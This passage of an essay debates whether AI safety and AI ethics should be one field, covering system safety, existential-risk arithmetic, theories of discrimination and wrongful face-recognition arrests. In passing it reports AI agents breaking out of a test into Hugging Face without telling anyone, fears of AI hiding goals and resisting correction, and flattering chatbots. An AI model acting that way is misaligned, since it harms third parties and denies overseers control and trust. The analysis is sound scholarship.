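The two philosophers also have arguments about how actual researchers and companies behave, including one about gatekeeping. Two teams could run the same experiment on a present-day model, with only one claiming that the results will carry over to more powerful systems. Under the Catastrophic Conception, only that team has done safety research, although the claim is separate from what the experiment contributes. The people who make this claim will mostly be those who already think the field is about catastrophe.

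This is a real drawback of the narrow definition. But the Safety Conception also sorts projects by their aims. If one team makes a model more robust to prevent accidents, and another does identical work only to sell more subscriptions, the second team is not doing AI safety under this conception.

Another argument is about "safety-washing". If safety means only preventing future catastrophes, a company can talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. But a wide definition allows a different kind of safety-washing. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, relay the worry that once people conflate safety with other valuable properties, a developer can present ordinary gains in a model's abilities as advances in safety.

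An obvious objection to the Safe Scenario is that work on catastrophic risk would lose priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. Funders would still put it first if it reduced harm more than work on bias does, and if it didn't, putting it first would make people less safe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that it doesn't reduce harm more than work on bias.

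The reply is sound as far as it goes, since defining a category doesn't decide how to divide resources. But they give no estimate to support the suspicion. Many people who use the narrow definition believe the opposite, because they think even a small chance of extinction outweighs a great deal of lesser harm, and the definition can't settle which view is right.

One practical recommendation is that research on social harms and on catastrophic harms should appear at the same conferences and in the same publications. Another is that people who study abusive output should follow research on the internal workings of models, and people who study deception by AI should learn from research on misinformation. Funders should also be open to projects that never mention catastrophe, and AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

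Most of this is good advice under any definition. Roytburg and Miller also recommend shared research programmes and venues. The recommendation about teams is the least convincing, since a hospital has one overall purpose but still keeps its surgeons and psychiatrists in separate departments.

### Accidents in whole systems

People who study industrial accidents have reached a similar conclusion in a different way. *System safety*, a branch of safety engineering, treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the people who operate it and the rules they work under. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the lessons of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field, to AI. Leveson starts from the premise that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. An accident can happen even when every component works as designed.

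One of Dobbe's examples is predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur. Even if engineers correct the forecasts for statistical bias, officers who already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily and use their own discretion there will keep making more arrests in those places, and those arrests become training data for the next model. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but police patrol one twice as much. They might record twice as many arrests there, and a model trained on arrests would then forecast twice as much crime.

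No fault inside the police forecasting model explains the discrimination. An engineer will find the discrimination only if she defines the system to include where the data came from and what police do with the forecasts. If she does, an ordinary safety analysis can detect it.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Dobbe, describes much the same pattern in fatal accidents. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car on a test drive killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing the road outside a crosswalk, and the software did not identify her. The operator had been looking at a phone. The car had an operator because vehicles under test are expected to make mistakes. Uber's managers could check operators' behavior after test drives but rarely did. Federal transport-accident investigators gave the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause,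 which is the kind of institutional explanation that people associate with ethics researchers.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal makes it especially hard to keep discrimination out of AI safety. The authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Dobbe writes that algorithms discriminated by ethnicity and income. Many families fell into debt and had to sell their homes, and some people killed themselves.

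Dobbe analyses the case with what engineers call a *process model*. Anyone who controls a process needs a goal that includes safety limits, a way to act on the process, feedback about its current state, and an understanding of how it behaves. The Dutch authorities could act, but they relied on illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards, and did not understand what a false accusation would do to a family. A process model also fits the Hugging Face break-in, where the missing element was feedback, since the agents alerted no human.

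Laura Weidinger and colleagues made the general case in 2023 by proposing a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. In a passage that Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote, they argue that this approach can accommodate the risks that concern both communities. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to making engineering methods a condition of membership in the field, but they agree that bias belongs in it. Kirk-Giannini later co-wrote *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) with the safety researchers Victoria Krakovna, David Krueger and others, so the approach has support among people who work on advanced systems.

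System safety can trace how a loss happens, but someone first has to decide what counts as a loss. Fearnley and Habli point out that safety science has traditionally concentrated on much the same harms as Guide 51, and has treated injustice as peripheral, if it considered it at all. They call the recent widening of this focus *concept creep*, a psychologist's term for the gradual broadening of what harm-related words mean.

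Fearnley and Habli's two main examples of new territory for safety engineering are systemic injustice and existential risk. On their account, then, anyone who appeals to the engineering tradition to exclude bias from AI safety has a problem, because that tradition has little room for takeover either. The existential risks they have in mind include the loss of human agency and autonomy, which a bloodless takeover would involve. They also include extinction, though it may seem odd to call that a new kind of harm when it would kill everyone and death is a familiar harm.

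They do not decide whether the widening is good or bad. They think it might help safety assessors notice how different risks interact, and force developers to specify which harms they have addressed. But they also think some distinction between fields could help assign responsibilities and choose methods, and that the word "safety" may stop being useful if everything is a safety issue.

### Bias as misalignment

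Alignment research also gives reason to doubt the boundary. If alignment means getting a system to do what people actually want, biased systems are existing examples of misalignment. Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* (2020) is the best-known statement of this view. It discusses racially skewed risk scores in criminal justice alongside a game-playing program that learned to collect points instead of finishing a boat race. In both cases, the system was optimized for a measure that differed from what people wanted.

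The history of the field gives this argument some support. According to *Alignment and safety part one what is AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, racial and gender bias were major targets of early alignment and safety work on language models.

The hiring model fits the pattern well. The employer wanted the best candidates, but the model's objective was to match past decisions that favoured men.

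But if the employer wants to hire men, the model does exactly what its operator intended, and the women are no better off. So discrimination counts as misalignment in every case only if alignment means respecting the interests of everyone affected. That definition again raises the question of whose values count, which Roytburg and Miller assign to ethics researchers.

Raji and Dobbe make a related criticism of the 2016 definition of accidents, which is based on the designer's intentions. They argue that an objective can benefit the company that builds a system while harming other people, sometimes with the company's knowledge. Their example is Netflix, which faced a class action for exposing subscribers' private records in a contest to improve its recommendations. The contest may well have improved the recommendations, but that did not address the subscribers' complaint.

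Misaligned systems also differ in how hard they are to correct. A biased hiring model does not resist being retrained or switched off, and an employer that audits it has a good chance of finding the bias. People fear that an advanced AI system might hide what it is doing and work against anyone who tries to correct it, in which case an audit might find nothing.

Resistance to correction is probably the best reason to treat takeover as a special problem, and it doesn't depend on counting deaths. But it would not restore the usual boundary between safety and ethics. A language model that helps someone engineer a pathogen doesn't resist correction either, so it would be in the same category as a discriminatory hiring model.

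### Harms that accumulate

One can also accept that AI safety is about existential catastrophe and still deny that it can ignore smaller harms. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause such a catastrophe. On the *decisive* hypothesis, it comes as an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many lesser disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change is similar in that many minor emissions add up to a major harm.

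In this mechanism, a disturbance starts in one part of society, spreads to connected parts, grows through feedback, and eventually pushes the whole system past a threshold. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040, where automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025 and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of all wealth. In this world, fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, and mass surveillance has spread to democracies.

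Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. A healthier world might have recovered, but in this one the blackouts set off economic crashes and riots. False stories already circulating make it harder to restore order, governments fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

If accumulating social harms could lead to catastrophe, researchers who study only takeover would miss part of the existential risk. Kasirzadeh concludes that separating social from existential risks is "epistemically unsound" in this context, and that the way social risks compound deserves as much study as the failures of superintelligence. Preventing takeover requires central control of advanced AI development, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation, while preventing harms from accumulating requires a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they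 find, as financial regulators do with risks to the banking system.

She considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. But the pandemic is better evidence that shocks spread than that societies cannot recover from them, since the same connections were later used to distribute vaccines.

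Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh thinks this complexity makes the accumulative model more realistic and is a reason to build better monitoring. She also acknowledges that researchers still need simulations to test the hypothesis and methods to calculate how small risks combine. Until they have these, her claim that the accumulative hypothesis is not inherently less plausible than the decisive one mainly reflects how little anyone knows about either.

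The safety community is already familiar with the idea of a slow catastrophe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included one in which evolutionary development erodes humanity's potential or its core values, perhaps over a long time. Kasirzadeh notes that not everyone who works on existential risk holds the decisive view. She adds an account of how familiar social harms could start a slow catastrophe.

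This argument removes more of the boundary for some harms than for others. Kasirzadeh grants in a footnote that not all social risks have existential implications. Her scenario relies on manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. Discrimination has its own heading in her earlier list of social risks, but it appears only briefly in the scenario, as discriminatory profiling, and the scenario would unfold in much the same way without it. The scenario also includes attacks on power grids and engineered pathogens, which already count as safety problems under the companies' frameworks. So the argument makes a good case for bringing mass surveillance and unemployment into AI safety, but a much weaker case for including the hiring model or the wrongful arrest.

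Even where the argument succeeds, it may give the wrong reason for caring. It would make the man's arrest matter because cases like his could contribute to the collapse of civilization, whereas most people think it matters because of what it did to him.

A weaker version of the argument avoids this problem. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that safety assessments should cover harms that build up through everyday use, whether or not they end in collapse. Its case study is conversational AI, including chatbots that flatter their users. The same reasoning applies to hiring. One employer's software may reject a woman for one job, but if a hundred employers use the same software, she may struggle to find work at all. An assessment of any single rejection would miss this cumulative effect.

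### What the Safety Conception leaves out

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that even this wide definition leaves out a good deal of moral work on AI. Questions about who holds power over AI systems, and whether they hold it legitimately, are not naturally questions about harm. Some people value transparency for its own sake. Accountability aims mainly at justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and a right to an explanation may help a rejected applicant challenge a decision without improving later decisions. Research on how AI could help people flourish also falls outside the definition.

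Some fairness research may also fall outside AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that AI safety researchers largely take for granted that certain outcomes are harmful and that they can tell when those outcomes occur. By that description, a project to reduce a measured gap between men and women in a hiring model's rankings would normally count as AI safety, but one that asks whether any such measure captures fairness might not.

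So the Safety Conception moves the boundary without removing it. In the Dutch scandal, redesigning the fraud software to accuse fewer innocent families would count as AI safety research, but working out what the state owed to the families it had already ruined would count only if that work also aimed to prevent future harm.

The Hague District Court's 2020 ruling on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting benefit and tax fraud, is another example. As Dobbe recounts, the court found that SyRI and its legislation violated the European Convention on Human Rights, and that the legislation did not specify which facts could justify treating someone as a higher risk. This objection concerns the system's legitimacy and would stand even if every accusation had been correct.

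The new boundary is less rigid than the usual one, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow a project to belong to more than one field. A study of face-matching errors can belong to both safety and ethics. But they want governments to consult people about AI safety to the extent that those people know how to prevent harm. A civil-rights lawyer could advise a safety committee on how to avoid wrongful arrests. If she also objected to police scanning faces at a lawful demonstration, which may wrong the marchers without harming them, her objection would probably be off topic.

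## The argument for keeping safety and ethics apart

If a civil-rights lawyer's objection has no place on a safety committee, that is a problem for people who want safety and ethics to be one field. People who want two fields can say that the committee was right to consider only harm and that someone else should hear the lawyer. Others defend the separation because they think extinction outranks every other concern, or because they want "safety" to keep a usable meaning. Some well-known ethics researchers also want to keep the fields apart, because they regard safety researchers' central fear as a fantasy.

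### Scale and irreversibility

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) argues that on many theories of value, even a fairly small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value (the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability). His rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe.

The argument has force even if only people alive today count. A 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion of them amounts to 80 million expected deaths. In 2019 a board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people. By this measure, a 1 per cent chance of extinction is as bad as a pandemic that is sure to kill 80 million. Discriminatory software can't plausibly kill that many people.

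But 80 million is the size of the risk, and a funder needs to know how much of it a project would remove. That depends on the chance of the catastrophe, the chance that the work helps, the share of the risk it removes if it does help, and the number of lives at stake. Multiplying the four gives the expected number of lives saved:

| Chance of catastrophe | Chance the work helps | Share of risk removed | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved |
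|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 8 billion | 800,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 8 billion | 8,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 8 billion | 800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 800 billion, with future people | 800,000 |

Suppose a health programme could save 10,000 lives for the same money. The programme does worse than the project in the first and last rows and better in the other two, but nobody has measured the numbers on which the comparison depends.

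Whether to count future people is a moral question. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead lists four such questions that affect how we should rank global priorities. He defends the views that it is important that people exist in the future, that each further period of flourishing adds no less than the one before, that future benefits should not be discounted, and that we should maximise expected value in one-off gambles with low odds and high stakes. Together, these views strongly suggest that reducing existential risk is probably the most urgent global priority, ahead of even the most cost-effective health programmes in poor countries.

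*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) quotes Bostrom's argument that, given a 1 per cent chance of a future with $10^{52}$ happy lives, cutting existential risk by a billionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. By that reasoning, nobody should spend anything on preventing wrongful arrests, or even on preventing AI takeover if some less likely project promised enough additional lives. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning *fanaticism*. *Exceeding Expectations* also points out that the standard axioms of rational choice don't require anyone to maximise the expected number of lives saved, even if every life counts equally. A person can consistently prefer saving 1,000 people for certain to a one-in-a-million chance of saving two billion.

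Risk aversion can also make a catastrophe count for more. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses a panel of physicists' upper bound of 2 in 100 million on the chance of a collider experiment ending in global disaster. The panel's leader thought it absurd to multiply this by the world's population. The paper argues that for a risk-averse person the gamble is at least as unacceptable as the certain loss of the expected number of lives, about 160 at today's population. So risk aversion could favour either side, depending on whether someone mainly fears wasting her effort or the catastrophe itself.

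Harris notes in a *Summary* of work by the philosopher David Thorstad that some people conclude that making extinction slightly less likely matters far more than tackling poverty or racial injustice. Thorstad disputes this conclusion. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), he argues that three common mistakes inflate the value of reducing such risks. One is to ignore background risk, the chance that people who escape one catastrophe will die in the next.

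His *High risk, low reward* argues that the more dangerous the world is, the weaker the case for astronomical value becomes. A simple model helps to explain why. Suppose humanity faces the same chance $r$ of extinction in every century, and each century it survives is worth $v$. The expected value of the future is

$$v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

A project that removes a fraction $f$ of this century's risk $r$ raises the chance of surviving the century by $fr$. Surviving is worth $v/r$, the value of this century plus the expected value of all later ones. The project is therefore worth $fr \times v/r = fv$. Even a project that removes the whole risk is worth only $v$, the value of one century of human life, however long the future might be.

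That is still a great deal, but it isn't astronomical. To get Bostrom's figures, one has to expect the danger to become very low and stay low. The danger from AI might do that if people have to solve alignment only once. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, adds that even a constant risk could be much lower than the 0.1 per cent a year that the economist Nicholas Stern assumed. Another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. At 0.1 per cent a year humanity can expect about 1,000 more years, and at 0.01 per cent about 10,000. Someone who finds both rates equally credible should expect about 5,500 years, 5,000 of which come from the lower rate.

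None of this changes the figure of 80 million expected deaths among people now alive. Häggström still accepts the case based on future generations, but he has lost his enthusiasm for using it in public. He thinks it is simpler to stress that all of us, and the people we love, risk being killed by AI within years.

The argument then depends mostly on how likely takeover is. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, suggest that disagreement about this likelihood is arguably one of the root differences between the camps. Alignment researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while ethics researchers consider that extremely unlikely or even impossible in the foreseeable future. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about takeover may favour many causes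 besides present-day harms from AI, including poverty, global health and climate change.

A very low estimate also needs care. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster really gives its probability if her argument is sound. Writing $X$ for the disaster and $A$ for the argument's being sound,

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

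Suppose a critic argues that the chance of takeover is one in a million. She is 90 per cent confident in her argument, and without it she would put the chance at 1 per cent. Her overall estimate should then be about 0.1 per cent, a thousand times higher than her argument implies. The same calculation counts equally against confident predictions of doom, because a 50 per cent estimate also depends on an argument that may be wrong.

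Estimates of expected deaths, even if correct, can only be used to rank projects. They don't show that safety and ethics are different subjects, since they measure a takeover and a fatal police error on the same scale. Heart disease and snakebite both belong to medicine, even though heart disease kills far more people.

Irreversibility gives a better reason for a separate field. Engineers normally learn from accidents. After the Uber crash in Tempe, investigators could work out what had gone wrong, and other companies could read their findings. Nobody could do that after extinction, so researchers have to anticipate the failure without having seen it. One reply is that humanity will have several chances to intervene before such a threat materialises. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviews this and other arguments and finds that none gives a compelling reason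 to lower the priority of existential risk.

Still, engineers can learn something from failures that everyone survives. The Hugging Face break-in taught them something about agents that escape their tests. The need to prevent a first failure also applies to engineered epidemics and nuclear war, so it justifies a field that studies catastrophes in general, with AI as only one part.

### Wrongs without harm

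Some philosophers think that discrimination is wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with harm. If they are right, a field that aims to prevent harm could succeed completely and still leave some discrimination unaddressed. That would be a reason to keep safety and ethics apart even if a difference in scale is never enough to put two problems in different categories.

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman, in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, that is, treats them as having lower moral worth than others. Whether an act demeans people depends on what it expresses in its social setting, so an act can demean them without a bad motive or a bad effect. Benjamin Eidelson, in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), focuses instead on how the decision-maker deliberates. He argues that discrimination is intrinsically wrong when it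 shows disrespect, for example by giving some people's interests less weight than they deserve.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen rejects both explanations. In *Born Free and Equal?* (2014), he defends a harm-based account, arguing that wrongful discrimination is wrong because it makes people worse off. In his account, harm to people who are already badly off counts for more.

Suppose the hiring model takes ten points off every woman's score. One applicant has so little experience that she would have missed the shortlist anyway, and she never learns of the deduction. Hellman and Eidelson can both say that the employer wronged her, at least if it knew about the deduction. Lippert-Rasmussen has to say either that she was harmed after all or that her own case involves no wrong of this kind, even though the rule is wrong because it harms other women.

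Most people probably feel that she has a complaint. A defender of the harm-based account can reply that we are so used to such rules doing harm that we condemn them even in the rare case where they do none. This reply is hard to test, because any example realistic enough to trust will also involve some harm.

If Hellman or Eidelson is right, or if fairness is at least partly about how people fare compared with one another, then making an AI system less harmful and making it fairer are different tasks. Suppose face-matching software wrongly matches 10 of every 100,000 people in one group and 50 of every 100,000 in another, and an update lowers these figures to 2 and 45. Everyone is safer, and on the harm-based account the police should install the update. But the second group's risk of a false match has gone from five times the first group's to more than 22 times. If people in the second group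 ask why the company fixed the software mostly for other people, telling them that their own risk also fell doesn't answer their question.

The company might have a good answer, perhaps that the remaining errors were much harder to remove. The example shows only that a question remains after someone has counted the harm, not that the police should refuse the update. A safety researcher who has met every standard of her field may have no training in how to answer that question.

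Whether unfairness is only a harm or also a wrong would also affect what can justify discrimination. If it is only a harm, an employer can in principle defend a biased hiring model by showing that it prevents more harm elsewhere. If it is a wrong, the women it disadvantages can object that their claim to equal treatment could not be traded away, much as a court would not excuse a wrongful conviction because it deterred burglars.

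This is the best case for a difference in kind, but software complicates it. A hiring model has no attitudes, so it cannot disrespect anyone. On Eidelson's account, the wrong has to lie with people, such as an employer who knew about the bias and did nothing. If the software relied on a correlate of sex that no one had reason to suspect, it may be hard to find any disrespect. Hellman's account handles this case better because social meaning doesn't depend on anyone's thoughts, though it is unclear what a pattern hidden in a model's weights expresses to anybody. The harm-based account explains the case most easily, because the women lost jobs. Much of what researchers call algorithmic discrimination is unintended in this way, and the argument from wrongs is weakest as a reason to exclude it from a field about harm.

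A bloodless, benevolent takeover further complicates the case, because it too would wrong people without necessarily making them poorer or less healthy. Harms and wrongs do differ in kind, but safety and ethics each deal with both. Sorting cases by that difference would group the hidden ten-point deduction with the takeover as wrongs, and a face matcher's unsuspected errors with the engineered pathogen as harms.

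### Whether a broad term can guide anything

Other defenders of the boundary argue on practical rather than moral grounds. They think a word that covers every problem with AI is too broad to guide action, so people worried about deepfakes, for example, should talk about deepfakes. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group known for its work on existential risk, told Albergotti, "It's better to just be more precise about the concerns that you have."

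Suppose a company records every insult from its chatbot and every escape by one of its AI agents as a "safety incident". The board then learns that incidents fell from 5,000 last month to 4,000 this month, but it cannot tell from the total whether the 4,000 include an escape.

Others shared Yudkowsky's suspicion that people had widened the term deliberately. Mike Solana, a vice president at the venture firm Founders Fund and a frequent critic of content moderation, told Albergotti that the "purposeful confusion of terms" helped people whose real interest was diversity. *the failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, an outsider's critique of the movement against extinction risk, also describes people with smaller concerns as having co-opted the name "AI safety". None of this is strong evidence that the widening was deliberate. Nelson claims that the narrow sense is the newer one,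 and if so, the people who use it could themselves be accused of co-opting the term.

A better argument for a protected term is that societies neglect rare catastrophes even when experts agree about them. The 2019 report that warned of a pandemic estimated that adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. Governments did not pay for it, and after COVID-19 they still funded only a fraction of what was needed. Voters reward governments more for disaster relief than for prevention. A field with its own name and budget gives a neglected danger permanent advocates, who might lose the argument for funding every year if they shared a budget with people working on problems already in the news.

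People who suffer algorithmic discrimination have a similar difficulty, though. A rejected applicant rarely knows how the software scored her, so she doesn't complain either. If neglect justifies a protected budget for work on takeover, it might also justify one for work on discrimination.

The argument about precision also doesn't give anyone a special claim to the word "safety". "Medicine" covers colds and cancer, and the word is still useful because hospitals use narrower terms when they need them. The board in the example needs separate counts of insults and escapes, but it can have them under any heading. If people who mean deepfakes should say so, then people who mean takeover should say "takeover". This supports using more specific terms in general, much like the ISO/IEC advice to replace "safety helmet" with "protective helmet". Bristow and colleagues add that reserving "safety" for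 extinction is itself misleading, because it implies that biased law enforcement software isn't a matter of safety for the people it affects.

A narrow movement may also be weak. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says the field debated in private for years, among researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach. It argues that established advocates may have to give up some control of their story to gain public support. Albergotti's sources feared that a broad agenda would instead bring in political quarrels and lose the field its support. Both could be right at different times. Experts may get further alone when setting a technical standard for testing models, but they will probably need allies to pass a law.

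People who regard AI as a normal technology might draw the boundary elsewhere. They can agree that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. But if AI mainly makes existing dangers worse, then epidemiologists should deal with AI-assisted epidemics and security engineers with AI-assisted hacking, and neither group needs to wait for researchers to align a model. On this view, the term "AI safety" shouldn't be reserved for extinction risk, and much of the work on catastrophes doesn't belong under it.

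### Ethics researchers who reject a merger

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Three days later DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded, published a hostile reply by Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", the paper at the centre of Gebru's dispute with Google.

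They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks to identify synthetic media, but objected to its talk of "powerful digital minds". They argued that this language exaggerates what the systems can do, leads people to trust a chatbot's output uncritically, and makes the machine seem responsible when accountability belongs to the people who built it. They thought the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They asked for rules requiring companies to document their training data and models, and for the people most affected to have a say, including migrants at "digital border walls" and workers traumatised by filtering what the systems produce.

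If they are right, merging the fields would waste money and bring into ethics research an idea that makes companies harder to hold to account. Whether fears of takeover actually distract the public is a separate, empirical question. Bender has also objected that talk of a "schism" is ahistorical, since the word suggests a single community that later split. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "AI" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or near. That would leave both "AI safety" and "AI ethics" without a clear subject.

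The statement's strongest point is about accountability. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so in a test that OpenAI had set up, and blaming the agents would understate the company's responsibility. But the break-in also makes it harder to call the danger imaginary. Someone who denies that the agents have minds can still want an investigation into why they attacked another company when nobody had asked them to. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* makes a related point: even if dealing with familiar human failings would be enough to keep AI from destroying us, people may have to understand the extreme scenarios before they can deal with those failings.

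Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, gives a more practical reason for ethics researchers to be wary of a merger. She and her colleagues at Princeton studied how AI safety recruits people and spreads its ideas. They found that a growing number of newcomers had no connection with effective altruism or *longtermism*, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority, but still had to pass through institutions that those movements had shaped. A merger on those terms could look more like a takeover of the smaller field. Ahmed described safety advocates as looking hundreds of years ahead, but many of them now expect the decisive events within a decade.

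Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the most sweeping case against the safety field in their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, overlapping movements that promise a radically better future through technology. Gebru and Torres trace the goal of building AGI through these movements back to Anglo-American eugenics, and they accuse AGI's promoters of using the language of safety to avoid accountability. According to Häggström, Torres holds that even safety advocates who now want a slowdown cannot be trusted, because they will rejoin the race to build AGI as soon as they think alignment is solved.

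Häggström calls much of this "grievance archaeology". He concedes that Torres has some evidence, since the heads of the leading laboratories endorse safety in public while racing ahead, but he argues that an idea can have disreputable ancestors and still be true. He also objects to the way Gebru and Torres quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton called the replacement of humanity by digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, then added that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent attention. According to Häggström, Gebru and Torres cut the second part. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative about the people it covers.

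Apart from their historical argument, Gebru and Torres contend in their abstract that engineers can use standard principles to evaluate a system with a specific application, but that nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. A tester can count a gun detector's mistakes because it has one job, but can't list every task to check in a system that people can use for anything.

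Many safety researchers would accept most of that. They can test a model for particular dangerous abilities without defining AGI, but Häggström thinks the possibility that a system is hiding its goals is becoming a serious problem for evaluating the most advanced models. He also reports a growing feeling in the field that solving alignment may not be enough and that people may also have to slow AI down. Gebru and Torres similarly doubt that anyone should build AGI.

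Häggström's main reply to the ethics camp is that its dismissals depend on whether existential risk is real, which its members rarely argue. He argues that people can probably build machines, perhaps soon, that are much better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control, and that such machines may pursue goals that conflict with human welfare unless their builders take great care. He says comparing this to science fiction doesn't refute it, because people in 1920 would have said the same about a moon landing.

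That is fair, but showing that an objection is weak does not show that the risk is large. His psychological arguments are less convincing. He suggests, for instance, that people used to seeing every issue as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may struggle with a danger that would kill everyone. He labels this as speculation, but he is still dismissing his opponents' beliefs because of where they come from, which is close to what he dislikes in Gebru and Torres.

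Häggström wants the two fields to be allies against people who would develop AI as fast as possible. He borrows an argument from the blogger Scott Alexander. Shortly after ChatGPT's release, Alexander wrote that people who want less racist AI now and people who fear being killed by it later face the same obstacle, because the leading companies don't know how to control their systems. The argument is strongest when a chatbot produces slurs its maker didn't want. It is weaker for DAIR's complaints about exploited workers and taken data, because in those cases the companies did what they intended.

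However, the two fields can cooperate without merging. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* proposes that researchers keep their fields separate and work together on the problems they share, and Bristow and colleagues find that the two camps already support many of the same policies. Gebru and Yudkowsky, for example, could both sign a petition for slower development while rejecting each other's reasons for signing.

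## Who is exposed to harm from AI in policing, and who defines safety

A petition for slower AI development would do little for someone jailed over a false face match, since the police already have the software. About a tenth of American police departments use it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Some critics suspect that such arrests are treated as an ethics problem rather than a safety problem partly because of whom the police arrest.

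### From a face match to an arrest

A facial recognition search starts with a *probe image*, a picture of the person police want to identify, usually a still from a security camera. The software compares it with a *gallery*, a database of mugshots or driving-licence photos, and ranks the faces there by similarity. An officer picks a candidate from the list, often shows a witness that person's photo in a line-up, and then applies for an arrest warrant.

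Each step can go wrong, and most apparently did in the case of Robert Dillon. In November 2023 a man tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. According to Dillon's lawsuit, as summarised in Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), the officer who watched the security footage photographed the screen with his phone instead of taking a copy. The suspect's face came out grainy, partly in shadow and at an angle. An investigator ran those photos through facial recognition software, which returned Dillon, who lived 300 miles away, with a score of 93 per cent.

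The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face-matching software, warns against reading similarity scores as probabilities, so a score of 93 per cent does not by itself mean a 93 per cent chance that Dillon was the man. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* explains that each developer chooses its own scale.

NIST also distinguishes automated uses such as boarding an aircraft, which need a minimum similarity score, from police investigations, in which people review the most similar faces however low their scores are. A search without a minimum score always returns candidates, even when the culprit's photo isn't in the gallery and everyone on the list is therefore innocent.

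The officer then has to notice the mistake, which is hard when the software has picked someone who resembles the culprit. The Federation of American Scientists adds that the software is often better than people at comparing faces and makes its errors on difficult images, so a human check may miss them. Some mismatches were obvious, though. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, describe a man in New York who was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect. Both work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has represented several of the people arrested.

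A line-up is an independent check only if police suspect someone for a reason other than his appearance. If they suspect a man because his fingerprints were on the till, and a witness then picks out his face, they have two separate pieces of evidence. But if they suspect him because he looks like the culprit, the witness can only confirm the resemblance. The suspect will also probably look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up does, because police choose the other photos for their similarity to the suspect, as the ACLU explains in Dillon's lawsuit. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed line-ups of this kind.

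The judge or magistrate is the last check, but knows only what the police put in the application. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had sent a picture of the culprit to an email list for police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search and replied with her name. Yu and Wessler write that the police hid from the court that they were relying on that search.

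### Robert Williams in Detroit

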